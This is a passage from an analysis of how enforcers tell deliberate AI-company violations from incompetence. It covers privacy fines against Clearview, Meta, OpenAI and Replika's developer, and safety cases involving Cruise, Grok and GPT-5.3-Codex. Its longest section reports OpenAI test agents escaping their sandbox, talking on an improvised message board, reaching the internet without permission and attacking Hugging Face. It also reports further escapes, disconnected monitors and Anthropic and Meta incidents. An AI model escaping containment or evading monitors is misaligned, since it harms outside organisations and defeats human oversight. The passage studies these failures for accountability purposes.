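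A violation early in a company's life may deserve a little more attention than its size suggests. Hunter found that companies that were younger when they first broke environmental rules were more likely to break them again. The wider evidence on company age is mixed. Kedia and colleagues found that older companies had more years with violations, but that younger ones were at higher risk after accounting for other differences. Two other studies found that age made no difference to financial misconduct after accounting for company complexity. A developer's youth alone is therefore weak evidence about whether a first violation will lead to others.

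## Privacy cases against AI companies

Privacy regulators were fining AI companies years before SB 53 or the AI Act took effect. Their cases against Clearview AI, Meta, OpenAI and the developer of the chatbot Replika provide real examples for trying to distinguish deliberate violations from incompetence.

### Clearview AI

Clearview, a New York company, copies photographs of faces from websites and social media, converts each face into a biometric code, and sells searches of the resulting database. A police officer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets other pictures of that person and links to where they appeared. Clearview never asked the people in the photographs for permission. The GDPR treats such codes as especially sensitive, like medical records, and requires companies to have a special justification for using them. Five European regulators found that Clearview had broken the law.

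| Country | Date of fine | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the accompanying order |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for ignoring the accompanying orders |

The Dutch orders effectively require Clearview to end its current operations in the EU, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). The Dutch fine, like any under the GDPR, required at least negligence, but the authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, hinted that Clearview's managers may have knowingly allowed the violations. Tech Monitor quotes him as saying that directors are liable if they know of a violation, have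 the power to stop it and don't, because they then consciously accept it. He was announcing an investigation into whether Clearview's managers met that test, so this was only a suspicion.

Clearview told Tech Monitor that nothing it did would make it subject to the GDPR, and called the Dutch decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and ... unenforceable". "Unenforceable" could be a prediction that nobody will collect the fine, as well as a legal objection.

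British judges have taken the legal objection seriously. In October 2023 a tribunal held that Clearview was within the GDPR's territorial reach but that its work was of a kind the law excluded, as 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains. The reason was its customers. According to DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025), Clearview sold only to law enforcement and national security agencies outside the UK and the EU, and to their contractors. The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025, and A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO* notes that the lower tribunal must now hear the rest of Clearview's appeal. In December 2025 Clearview got permission to take the jurisdiction question to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). (The ICO is the UK's privacy regulator.)

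So Clearview could have held its view honestly. A tribunal had ruled in its favor seven months before the Dutch authority fined it in May 2024, but it did not use that ruling in the Netherlands. Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* reports that Clearview continued the violations after the Dutch investigation and lost the right to appeal the fine because it filed no objection. A company might stay away to avoid seeming to accept a regulator's authority, but that didn't stop Clearview from appealing in Britain.

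The Dutch authority said that earlier fines totaling more than $50 million had not led Clearview to change its practices either, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Evidence on payment is thinner, but an August 2025 update to Werner's *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection* (2024), a post on an AI auditing firm's blog, states that Clearview had not paid the Dutch fine and that the extra penalty was accruing.

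Ignoring the fines makes financial sense if nobody can collect them. The EU fines in the table, including the French addition, come to about €96 million. If Clearview saw a 5% chance (an invented figure) of ever having to pay, its expected cost was about €4.8 million.

Clearview behaved differently in American courts, which can seize its assets. In May 2022 it settled an American Civil Liberties Union suit under Illinois's biometric privacy law and agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies across the country. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a class-action settlement giving people in the database a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million, because Clearview could not afford a comparable sum in cash. Clearview admitted no wrongdoing in either case. The stake implies a value of about $225 million for the company, so paying the EU fines in full would have taken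 nearly half of that.

An enforcer can almost rule out incompetence, because collecting photographs is Clearview's whole business and regulators had repeatedly told it to stop. Its conduct probably combines calculation with good-faith disagreement. Clearview may well believe that European law doesn't apply to it, and it also seems to ignore the fines because it can. The contrast with its American settlements is only moderate evidence of calculation, since Clearview also had weaker grounds for denying that American law applied to it. Nobody has published an internal estimate of what the fines would cost, so the evidence doesn't establish that Clearview treated them as a business expense.

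### Meta

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has pursued Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, over privacy since 2011. It first alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then let others see it. Facebook settled without admitting the allegation. The resulting 2012 order barred the company from misleading users about privacy and required it to run a privacy program.

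In July 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order through settings that misled users about how much of their information their friends' apps could collect. It also alleged that Facebook had taken phone numbers that users supplied for account security and used them for advertising. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, and to accept a stricter order, again without admitting the allegations. A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020, according to the FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*. Rohit Chopra, one of two commissioners who voted against the settlement, argued that it did little to change the business model behind the violations.

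Facebook predicted the penalty well, setting aside $3 billion in April 2019 and warning investors that the total could reach $5 billion. But it made this estimate years after much of the conduct, so the estimate doesn't show that anyone had accepted the cost beforehand.

In 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had broken the 2020 order too. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023) lists alleged weaknesses in risk assessment, security controls and the supervision of outside developers, as well as an alleged misrepresentation about how much private data those developers could reach. Most of these are the kind of management failures an incompetent company would commit. The FTC proposed severe remedies, including a ban on making money from minors' data and limits on facial recognition, as The Record's *Meta loses court bid seeking to stop FTC from reopening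 privacy order* reports.

Meta's lawyer told the commissioners in November 2024 that the company "vigorously" disputed the facts, according to the FTC (2024) transcript, but argued that the FTC had no power to change the order even if its allegations were true. The FTC decided that it did have the power. Meta had already sued to stop the proceeding and lost at first, but an appeals court then revived the suit. In April 2026, three years after the FTC made its allegations, the government was opposing Meta's renewed request for a halt, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026). Because this dispute is about the FTC's authority to change the order, it reveals little about why Meta allegedly broke it.

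A better clue comes from a document that privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team wrote in 2021, which Motherboard, Vice's technology site, published in April 2022. The engineers warned that Facebook could not adequately control or explain how its systems used data, so it could not confidently promise regulators that it would not use a certain kind of data for a certain purpose. They compared the data to ink poured into a lake. Facebook replied that the document did not describe its extensive privacy controls and that it would be wrong to treat it as proof of noncompliance.

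Facebook made about $39 billion in profit in 2021, so it could afford to hire almost any engineer. But it lacked a record of where data had come from and what each system was allowed to do with it, and adding one to systems that had grown for years without it takes a long time. This could account for some conduct that looks deliberate. A phone number collected for security might end up in a shared data store, where advertising systems would use it without anyone having decided to misuse it. The FTC's allegation about phone numbers would be consistent with either deliberate misuse or this kind of accident.

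Still, the document was written nine years after the 2012 order and two years after the $5 billion settlement, so the incapacity may have been deliberate. It shows that some engineers understood the problem by 2021, but it doesn't show whether executives read their warning and chose not to fix the problem.

Meta has also shown that it can change its plans for a new use of data before launch, though it may have found its older systems much harder to fix. In June 2024 Ireland's privacy regulator persuaded it to pause plans to train AI models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices, a better way to object and new technical safeguards, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

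Some violations have causes other than poor data records. On November 14, 2026, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an €805 million fine against Meta over a Facebook feature that suggests photos for users to post. It found that the feature had accessed photos and videos on Android phones without valid consent since 2023, according to Xinhua's *Italy fines Meta 805 mln euros over access to Android users' data* (2026). Meta has 60 days to turn the feature off by default and ask for consent separately. It plans to appeal, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Meta to appeal Italy's €805 million fine over user photos*.

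Meta designed that permission request, so it presumably knew what it was asking users. The violation was therefore probably either calculated or based on a good-faith belief that a tap on an Android prompt was enough. According to Rijo (2026), in *Meta can halve Italy's €805m Facebook fine by complying, decision shows*, the Garante started at €700 million, added €105 million because of Meta's conduct, and will halve the total if Meta complies. Even the full fine is only about five days of Meta's 2025 profit.

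Incompetence best explains Meta's weak control over data, but it is at least plausible that Meta acted deliberately where a misleading setting or prompt brought in more data. Confidence in both explanations should be low because most of the American allegations remain unproved and the Italian decision is under appeal.

### OpenAI and Replika

The Garante was also the first European authority to fine the developer of a generative AI chatbot. Its case against OpenAI began after a bug on March 20, 2023, showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details. The Garante restricted the service ten days later. On April 11 it agreed to lift the restriction if OpenAI met nine conditions, such as publishing a privacy notice and asking users their age.

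In its final decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), Garante Privacy found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis for using personal data. It also found that OpenAI had failed to inform people properly, had no way to check users' ages, had not notified the Garante of a data breach, and had not carried out a public information campaign as ordered. The fine, announced in December 2024, was €15 million, or 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign in the Italian media.

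The largest part of the fine, €9 million, was for failures over legal basis, transparency and age checks. Another €5.68 million was for the information campaign, because OpenAI had placed newspaper notices and arranged an interview with its technology chief without first agreeing the content with the Garante. Only €320,000 was for the unreported data breach, which might have affected 440 Italian users.

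The Garante found every breach negligent and called the negligence serious. OpenAI had argued that it was a small research organization with limited resources, that it had not planned to run a major consumer service, and that it improved its practices quickly once ChatGPT grew. The Garante answered that companies must have the staff and systems their activities require, and that the GDPR applies before a company starts using personal data, whether or not the product succeeds. It took OpenAI's admission that it had turned to compliance after ChatGPT's success as proof of negligence. The Garante also found that the violations had given OpenAI a competitive advantage, but it did not treat that as evidence of intent.

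OpenAI in effect argues that it was incompetent, and other facts support this. The first draft of its privacy risk assessment dates from February 24, 2023, twelve weeks after ChatGPT's launch. It reported the data breach, but to a regulator without jurisdiction instead of to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. That mistake suggests confusion, because it gained OpenAI nothing and a company trying to hide the breach would be unlikely to tell any regulator.

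Legal uncertainty only partly excuses OpenAI. Whether a developer may train a model on personal data from the web was uncertain in 2022, and the EDPB issued its first Europe-wide opinion on the subject only in December 2024. But the Garante faulted OpenAI for being unable to show that it had chosen a legal basis before it started training, not for choosing the wrong one. That duty has applied since the GDPR took effect in 2018. The violation is best classified as organizational incompetence, with moderate confidence. OpenAI may also have rushed the launch on purpose and accepted the risk of breaking privacy law, but no public document shows that.

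OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it went to court instead. In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance, annulled the Garante's entire decision. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU normally answers to the privacy authority of the country where that office is located. The Irish authority had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main EU office on February 15, 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its formal proceeding. The court held that the Garante should then have passed the case to Ireland. The Garante's findings no longer have legal force, but the court did not examine the violations or OpenAI's negligence. As of late 2026, there was no public sign that the Garante had appealed.

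The ruling could reward companies that open an office while a case is under way. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment by legal scholars, argues that Ireland probably can't punish conduct that ended before the Irish office existed, which may mean that no authority can. But OpenAI told the court that it had created its Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, six days before the Garante's first order. If that date is right, OpenAI did not create the subsidiary in response to the order, though it may have been preparing for European regulators in general.

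The same month, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million privacy fine against Amazon. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law but held that the regulator had not properly assessed fault or proportionality.

Replika is a "virtual friend" app from the San Francisco company Luka. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered it to suspend service in Italy because of risks to children. The Garante later found that Luka had no legal basis for using people's data and had run the app without a system for checking ages, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). It fined Luka €5 million and ordered it to comply with the GDPR. It also opened an inquiry into how Luka trained the model, according to Garante Privacy's *AI* (2025), which mentions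 a pending appeal.

Like the Dutch fine on Clearview, the fine on Luka implies at least negligence. Luka did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment, so its side of the case is largely unknown. Training a chatbot on users' conversations raised new legal questions, but the need to protect children from an app that talks about intimate subjects was fairly obvious. By 2025 Luka had added an age check, but the Garante judged it inadequate. A small company might not know how to build a better one, or might not want to lose young users. Incompetence is somewhat more likely, but Luka had two years' notice, so a deliberate violation is hard to dismiss.

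The size of a fine doesn't help distinguish deliberate violations from incompetence. The Garante later fined the developer of Character.AI, another companion chatbot, only €158,000 for violations that also concerned data and minors, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. Authorities also consider turnover and the number of people affected, so a fine 30 times larger needn't reflect worse intentions.

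### Which facts settled each classification

| Company | Most likely cause | Fact that weighed most | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview | Good-faith disagreement and calculation | It fought in Britain and settled in America, but neither objected nor complied in the Netherlands | High that it was not incompetence, moderate on the rest |
| Meta | Incompetence in tracking data, perhaps calculation in obtaining consent | Its own engineers warned that they could not control how systems used data | Low |
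| OpenAI | Incompetence | It reported a data breach to the wrong authority and assessed privacy risks after launch | Moderate |
| Luka | Incompetence, perhaps with calculation | Its age check was still inadequate two years after the suspension | Low |

A company's response to a regulator was useful evidence of its intent only after accounting for what the company stood to lose. OpenAI told the Garante that it had met seven of the nine conditions within 17 days. This speed was weak evidence of good faith, because OpenAI could not serve Italian users until it met the conditions, and a calculating company would have moved just as fast. Clearview had no customers to lose in the Netherlands, so its inaction there showed how it behaved when disobeying a regulator had few consequences.

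Different evidence could overturn each classification. If Clearview loses its last appeal in Britain and still refuses to comply there, its claim of good-faith disagreement will be hard to believe. For Meta, the crucial evidence would be a record showing that executives read the engineers' warning and decided against the repair. Records of why Luka's age check stayed weak could move that case either way, since they might show that the company had lost track of the problem or that it knew how many of its subscribers were teenagers.

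## Safety cases against AI companies

Regulators brought the privacy cases under laws they had enforced for years. Safety cases against AI companies mostly rely on new laws, or on old ones written without AI in mind, and few have reached an official finding. The case that went furthest concerned Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors.

### Cruise

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

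Cruise treated the dragging as a software fault and recalled its cars the next month to correct it. Its legal trouble came mostly from what it told regulators. The day after the crash, Cruise staff met officials from several agencies, including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. The staff played or tried to play a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise also omitted it from its written report to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's permits, partly on the ground that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise replied that it had shown the department the whole video.

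The best evidence of what Cruise knew is a January 2024 report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired. The firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with regulators.

Quinn Emanuel nevertheless concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive. It said Cruise's staff had intended to let the video show what happened, but a poor internet connection disrupted it in some of the meetings. It also said executives were preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed their car for the crash, when a human driver had hit the woman first. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, a lack of coordination, and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

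A company's own lawyers have an obvious reason to blame bad judgment rather than deceit, although this report was harsh enough to embarrass the client. More importantly, a bad connection can explain why officials missed part of a video, but not a gap in a written report. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. This is hard to reconcile with a series of honest mistakes, though it does not establish which executives, if any, wanted the dragging left out.

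Cruise's penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which was small next to the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into the company. Cruise paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA, then a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other executives and about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

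The false report was a knowing violation, so incompetence cannot be the whole explanation. But if anyone at Cruise weighed the risk of the omission, they judged it badly. It could gain the company only a few days or weeks, since the video existed and NHTSA could demand it, and if the omission was discovered, the company would lose the permission its whole business depended on. The facts best fit deliberate concealment by some of the staff, in a company too disorganized for anyone to stop them. Confidence that the concealment was deliberate should be high because of the admission, and confidence that disorganization allowed it should be moderate.

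### Grok

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly, and some of the pictures showed children.

xAI knew that people would use its image tools for sexual material, because it had offered a "spicy" mode since August 2025. Its own usage policy already banned sexualized images of children and pornographic images of real people. In early January, after the pictures had begun to cause an outcry, Musk answered some of the milder ones with laughing emojis. None of this establishes that anyone at xAI knew before the outcry that Grok would undress strangers on request, but xAI certainly had notice of it before it restricted the feature.

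Musk put the responsibility on users, who he said would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded illegal material. He said he knew of no naked images of minors and accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship.

On January 9, X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers. On January 14, it announced that it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from using Grok there to put real people in revealing clothing. X imposed this block within two weeks of the first complaints, so it probably had the technical ability from the start, which makes incompetence a weak explanation for the delay. The January 9 restriction is more ambiguous. Paying customers are easier to identify, so the limit may have been meant to deter abuse, but it also kept the feature available to the users who brought in money.

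By the end of January, the British communications regulator Ofcom, California's Attorney General and the European Commission had opened investigations, and the Attorney General had sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. The immediate outcome was a changed product, but none of these authorities had yet made a final finding that xAI or X broke the law.

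On those facts, xAI probably knew of a risk and accepted it, which is recklessness. Its motive is less clear. Musk may well believe what he says about censorship, since he has often objected publicly to content rules, but a looser image tool was also a selling point. Records of whether staff asked for limits before launch, and who refused them, would be the best evidence for distinguishing conviction from commercial interest.

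### GPT-5.3-Codex

The dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the meaning of OpenAI's own words. The company released the model in early February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires extra safeguards for models in that category, in case a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

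OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, citing its tests and the judgment of its internal Safety Advisory Group.

Critics dispute both OpenAI's reading of the documents and the facts. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project said that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If the group is right, OpenAI may have needed the safeguards even under its own reading.

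A firm that disagrees in good faith usually raises its objection before the breach. OpenAI was open about its interpretation but not early, since it published it in the safety report that accompanied the model. It could also have rewritten the framework, as SB 53 allows, and Calvin and the Midas Project both criticized it for not clarifying the wording first. That omission is slight evidence against a deliberate violation. A company that planned to skip the safeguards could easily and lawfully have changed the framework, and probably would have, unless it feared the publicity of weakening a promise just before releasing a riskier model.

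Ambiguity is a weaker excuse for a company that wrote the rule itself than for one interpreting a statute. SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements, so if a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincerity would not protect it from liability.

As of early December 2026, no official had publicly taken up the allegation. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It sued OpenAI in November, but over something else. If there was a violation, good-faith disagreement is the most likely cause, though confidence in this judgment is low. The most useful evidence would be the date when someone at OpenAI first interpreted the framework as including the autonomy condition. The defense is probably sincere if the drafters always understood the framework that way, but it would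 look much worse if that interpretation first appeared in the week the model crossed the threshold.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into computer systems. The models, running as agents, escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), which describes the suit Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on November 16, reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

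Bonta alleges in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. A company has to know about a sign to ignore it, but it may miss one simply because its monitoring is poor. Fifteen other attorneys general had also left both explanations open in an August letter to Altman, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), which attributed the danger to OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe.

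Bonta has a legal reason to allege both weak monitoring and knowledge. California's Unfair Competition Law does not generally require proof of intent, but it requires the court to consider willfulness when setting the penalty. He can therefore win on weak monitoring alone and ask for more money if he proves knowledge. His other claim is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, and California courts have required knowledge of the hazard in some nuisance cases, including one against makers of lead paint. That may be why the complaint also accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

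Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which published its own account of the attack on August 26. The table sorts the main facts by who vouches for them and which explanation they support.

| Fact | Standing | What it favors |
|---|---|---|
| In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Admitted by OpenAI | Knowledge, at least in one team |
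| On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | Admitted by OpenAI | Knowledge, if the staff understood what they saw |
| The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board | OpenAI's account | Poor coordination |
| OpenAI ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have | Admitted by OpenAI; California calls it deliberate | Knowledge of the danger |
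| OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until July 20 | Admitted by OpenAI | Weak monitoring |
| Staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several simultaneous tests | Press report cited by the 15 attorneys general | Weak monitoring |
| Earlier tests had produced cases of disconnected monitoring systems | Press report cited by the 15 attorneys general | Either, depending on who or what disconnected them |

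Together, the first three facts look like a case of knowledge scattered across a large company. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one team had seen the forbidden internet access more than a month before the July 5 incident. The leaders who dealt with that incident had the system rebuilt and let testing resume, and within days the agents had regained access to the internet. An American court that refuses to add together what different employees knew might find no intent here, but a European authority would need to prove only negligence, which would not be difficult.

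The decision on June 27 matters most. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarizes the company's full technical report, describes how responders traced the alert to agents using the message board to move through the network, and how on-call staff then decided that the evaluation did not have to stop. The staff saw the sign but may have taken it for odd but harmless behavior. They also had little obvious reason to take a serious risk knowingly, since stopping one test is presumably much less disruptive than delaying a release. An enforcer should ask for their messages from that night. A remark that a shutdown would delay a launch would point toward a deliberate violation, and so would evidence that anyone senior had told on-call staff to keep tests running.

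OpenAI conceded that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But recognizing that an agent has reached the internet without permission doesn't require hindsight, and the team that saw this in May apparently did recognize it.

The weaker safeguards are good evidence that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, but less good evidence that it knew the tests were dangerous. Developers remove some safeguards on purpose, because a model that refuses to attack anything can't show how well it attacks. This left only the test environment and the monitoring to protect outsiders, and OpenAI could have done more with them. According to CyberScoop, it later ran its automated review system over records of the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. So OpenAI had a tool that could probably have caught the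 attack, which weakens any claim that it lacked the means, though perhaps nobody thought to use the tool on internal tests.

Accounts also conflict on how OpenAI found out. California says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In OpenAI's August account, its own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and then notified Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced an intrusion on July 16, and KQED reports that it had detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI was late in both accounts, but in its own account its monitoring worked.

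### The 80 incidents and the subpoena

California also alleges that OpenAI concealed the extent of the problem. According to the complaint, the company recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports a further allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

If both numbers are right, the public had heard about at most a third of the incidents. But a company might publish only the serious cases, or find many of the others while searching its old records after July. It might also count differently when answering a subpoena, where leaving something out is dangerous, than when writing for the public. The numbers alone aren't enough to tell these possibilities from concealment. A list of all the incidents, with the severity of each and the date OpenAI learned of it, probably would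 be. If the 50 or more unpublished cases were as serious as the published ones and OpenAI had known about them for months, concealment would become the better explanation.

That list is roughly what Bonta says he cannot get. His office served a subpoena on September 30 and sued 47 days later. It alleges that OpenAI answered with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

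Refusing to hand over documents is weak evidence about why the attack happened. By November OpenAI faced investigations or suits from many states, and lawyers would advise any company in that position to release as little as possible. An honest but careless company might respond the same way as one that had weighed the risks and accepted them. The refusal does matter for remedies, because a court can't order the right repairs without knowing what failed.

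### What California wants, and OpenAI's answer

California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. It also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a misleading statement reached, and under that method one million misled users would bring the maximum to $5 billion.

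Calculating the profits to be surrendered would be difficult because most of the damage came from an unreleased internal OpenAI research model, which had earned nothing from customers. The state would probably have to argue that OpenAI's safety assurances brought in customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

Those assurances may be California's best way to prove knowledge. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, adds the allegation that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for. If OpenAI gave such an assurance in June, when one team already knew that agents had reached the internet, the assurance would be false whatever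 caused the failure, and California could then ask what the people who gave it knew.

The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, although a failure to follow the framework also sounds like a breach of SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI revealed it though the law did not require it to.

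Pusateri's main reply was that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This reply has some merit. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, notes that the evaluation nonprofit METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mostly on other AI systems, or on written instructions to the model, to control test models. If rivals had the same weakness, OpenAI's monitoring was less clearly the result of its own indifference. But companies can share a weakness because they share an incentive to hurry, and the reply does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards.

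After July, OpenAI mostly acted like a company trying to repair a fault. It says it isolated the model most responsible, delayed its training of new models, tightened internet access, and spent more on monitoring. On August 21 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, a change that would have covered the attack. A company content to keep running cheap, risky tests probably would not ask for that. But OpenAI risked little by asking. It did so in the last days of the legislative session, when it could not be sure the change would pass, and a stricter law would bind its competitors too. The Next Web notes that OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor models in training if the amendment failed.

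California alleges that OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks by OpenAI's agents, including one on foreign government databases that hold health information. The complaint's introduction does not date them. If some took place after OpenAI announced its repairs, the case for incompetence would weaken, because the company could no longer claim that it didn't know its test environments leaked.

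OpenAI most likely failed to stop the agents because of organizational incompetence (moderate confidence), which is compatible with a finding of recklessness. The team in May and the on-call staff in June knew enough to see a risk, but the company had no reliable way to turn what they knew into a decision. It is unclear whether OpenAI also understated the incidents on purpose.

### Anthropic's disclosures and the European Commission

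Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Meta disclosed a similar incident. By early December 2026, no court or regulator had made a finding about these incidents.

Reporting one's own failure is normally evidence of good faith, but it counts for less here because OpenAI had just admitted to a failure of its own. Once one leading developer had done so, journalists and officials were bound to ask the others, so a hidden breach was more likely to be discovered and admitting one would attract less attention. If Anthropic found its incidents only by searching its records after the news from OpenAI, it hadn't been monitoring closely enough when they happened. Knowing for weeks and waiting would be worse, so the date Anthropic first learned of each intrusion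 matters more than the date it published them.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said in October that the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, had sent companies requests for information about security, external evaluation, and monitoring of how models are used. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, one question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, and that the AI Office had judged the documents they first supplied voluntarily to be insufficient.

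Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It also wants to know whether the agents hit any EU-based organizations.

Whatever the Commission finds about fault, the companies have a serious legal argument that the AI Act does not apply. The Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during internal tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the duties to report serious incidents and secure a model apply once the developer has placed it on the market, which OpenAI never did with the main model involved in the attack. The people who spoke to Bloomberg think the incidents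 could still count as a failure to assess risk. The Commission may have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved, because it was not confined to internal use, though it played a smaller part. The attack on Hugging Face also took place about three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2.

If either company relies on the exemption, its disagreement would plausibly be in good faith, since nobody has yet tested where research ends under the Act. That would explain why a company thought it had no duty to the Commission, but not why it failed to notice its agents attacking strangers' computers. Weak monitoring is the most likely cause of that failure at Anthropic as well, though confidence should be low because nearly everything known about Anthropic's incidents comes from Anthropic.

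The requests may produce better evidence than the voluntary disclosures did, because the Commission can fine a company that gives a misleading answer or doesn't answer. A company that had merely lost track of its agents should be willing to hand over its logs.

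## Remedies for calculated violations

If Company A skipped its biological-weapons test because the likely penalty was smaller than the gain, advice and extra time won't stop it from doing so again. The enforcer has to make the violation unprofitable. It can take back the gain, raise the penalty or the chance of paying it, stop the company from selling the model, or make the responsible executives pay personally.

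### Profits, fines and daily penalties

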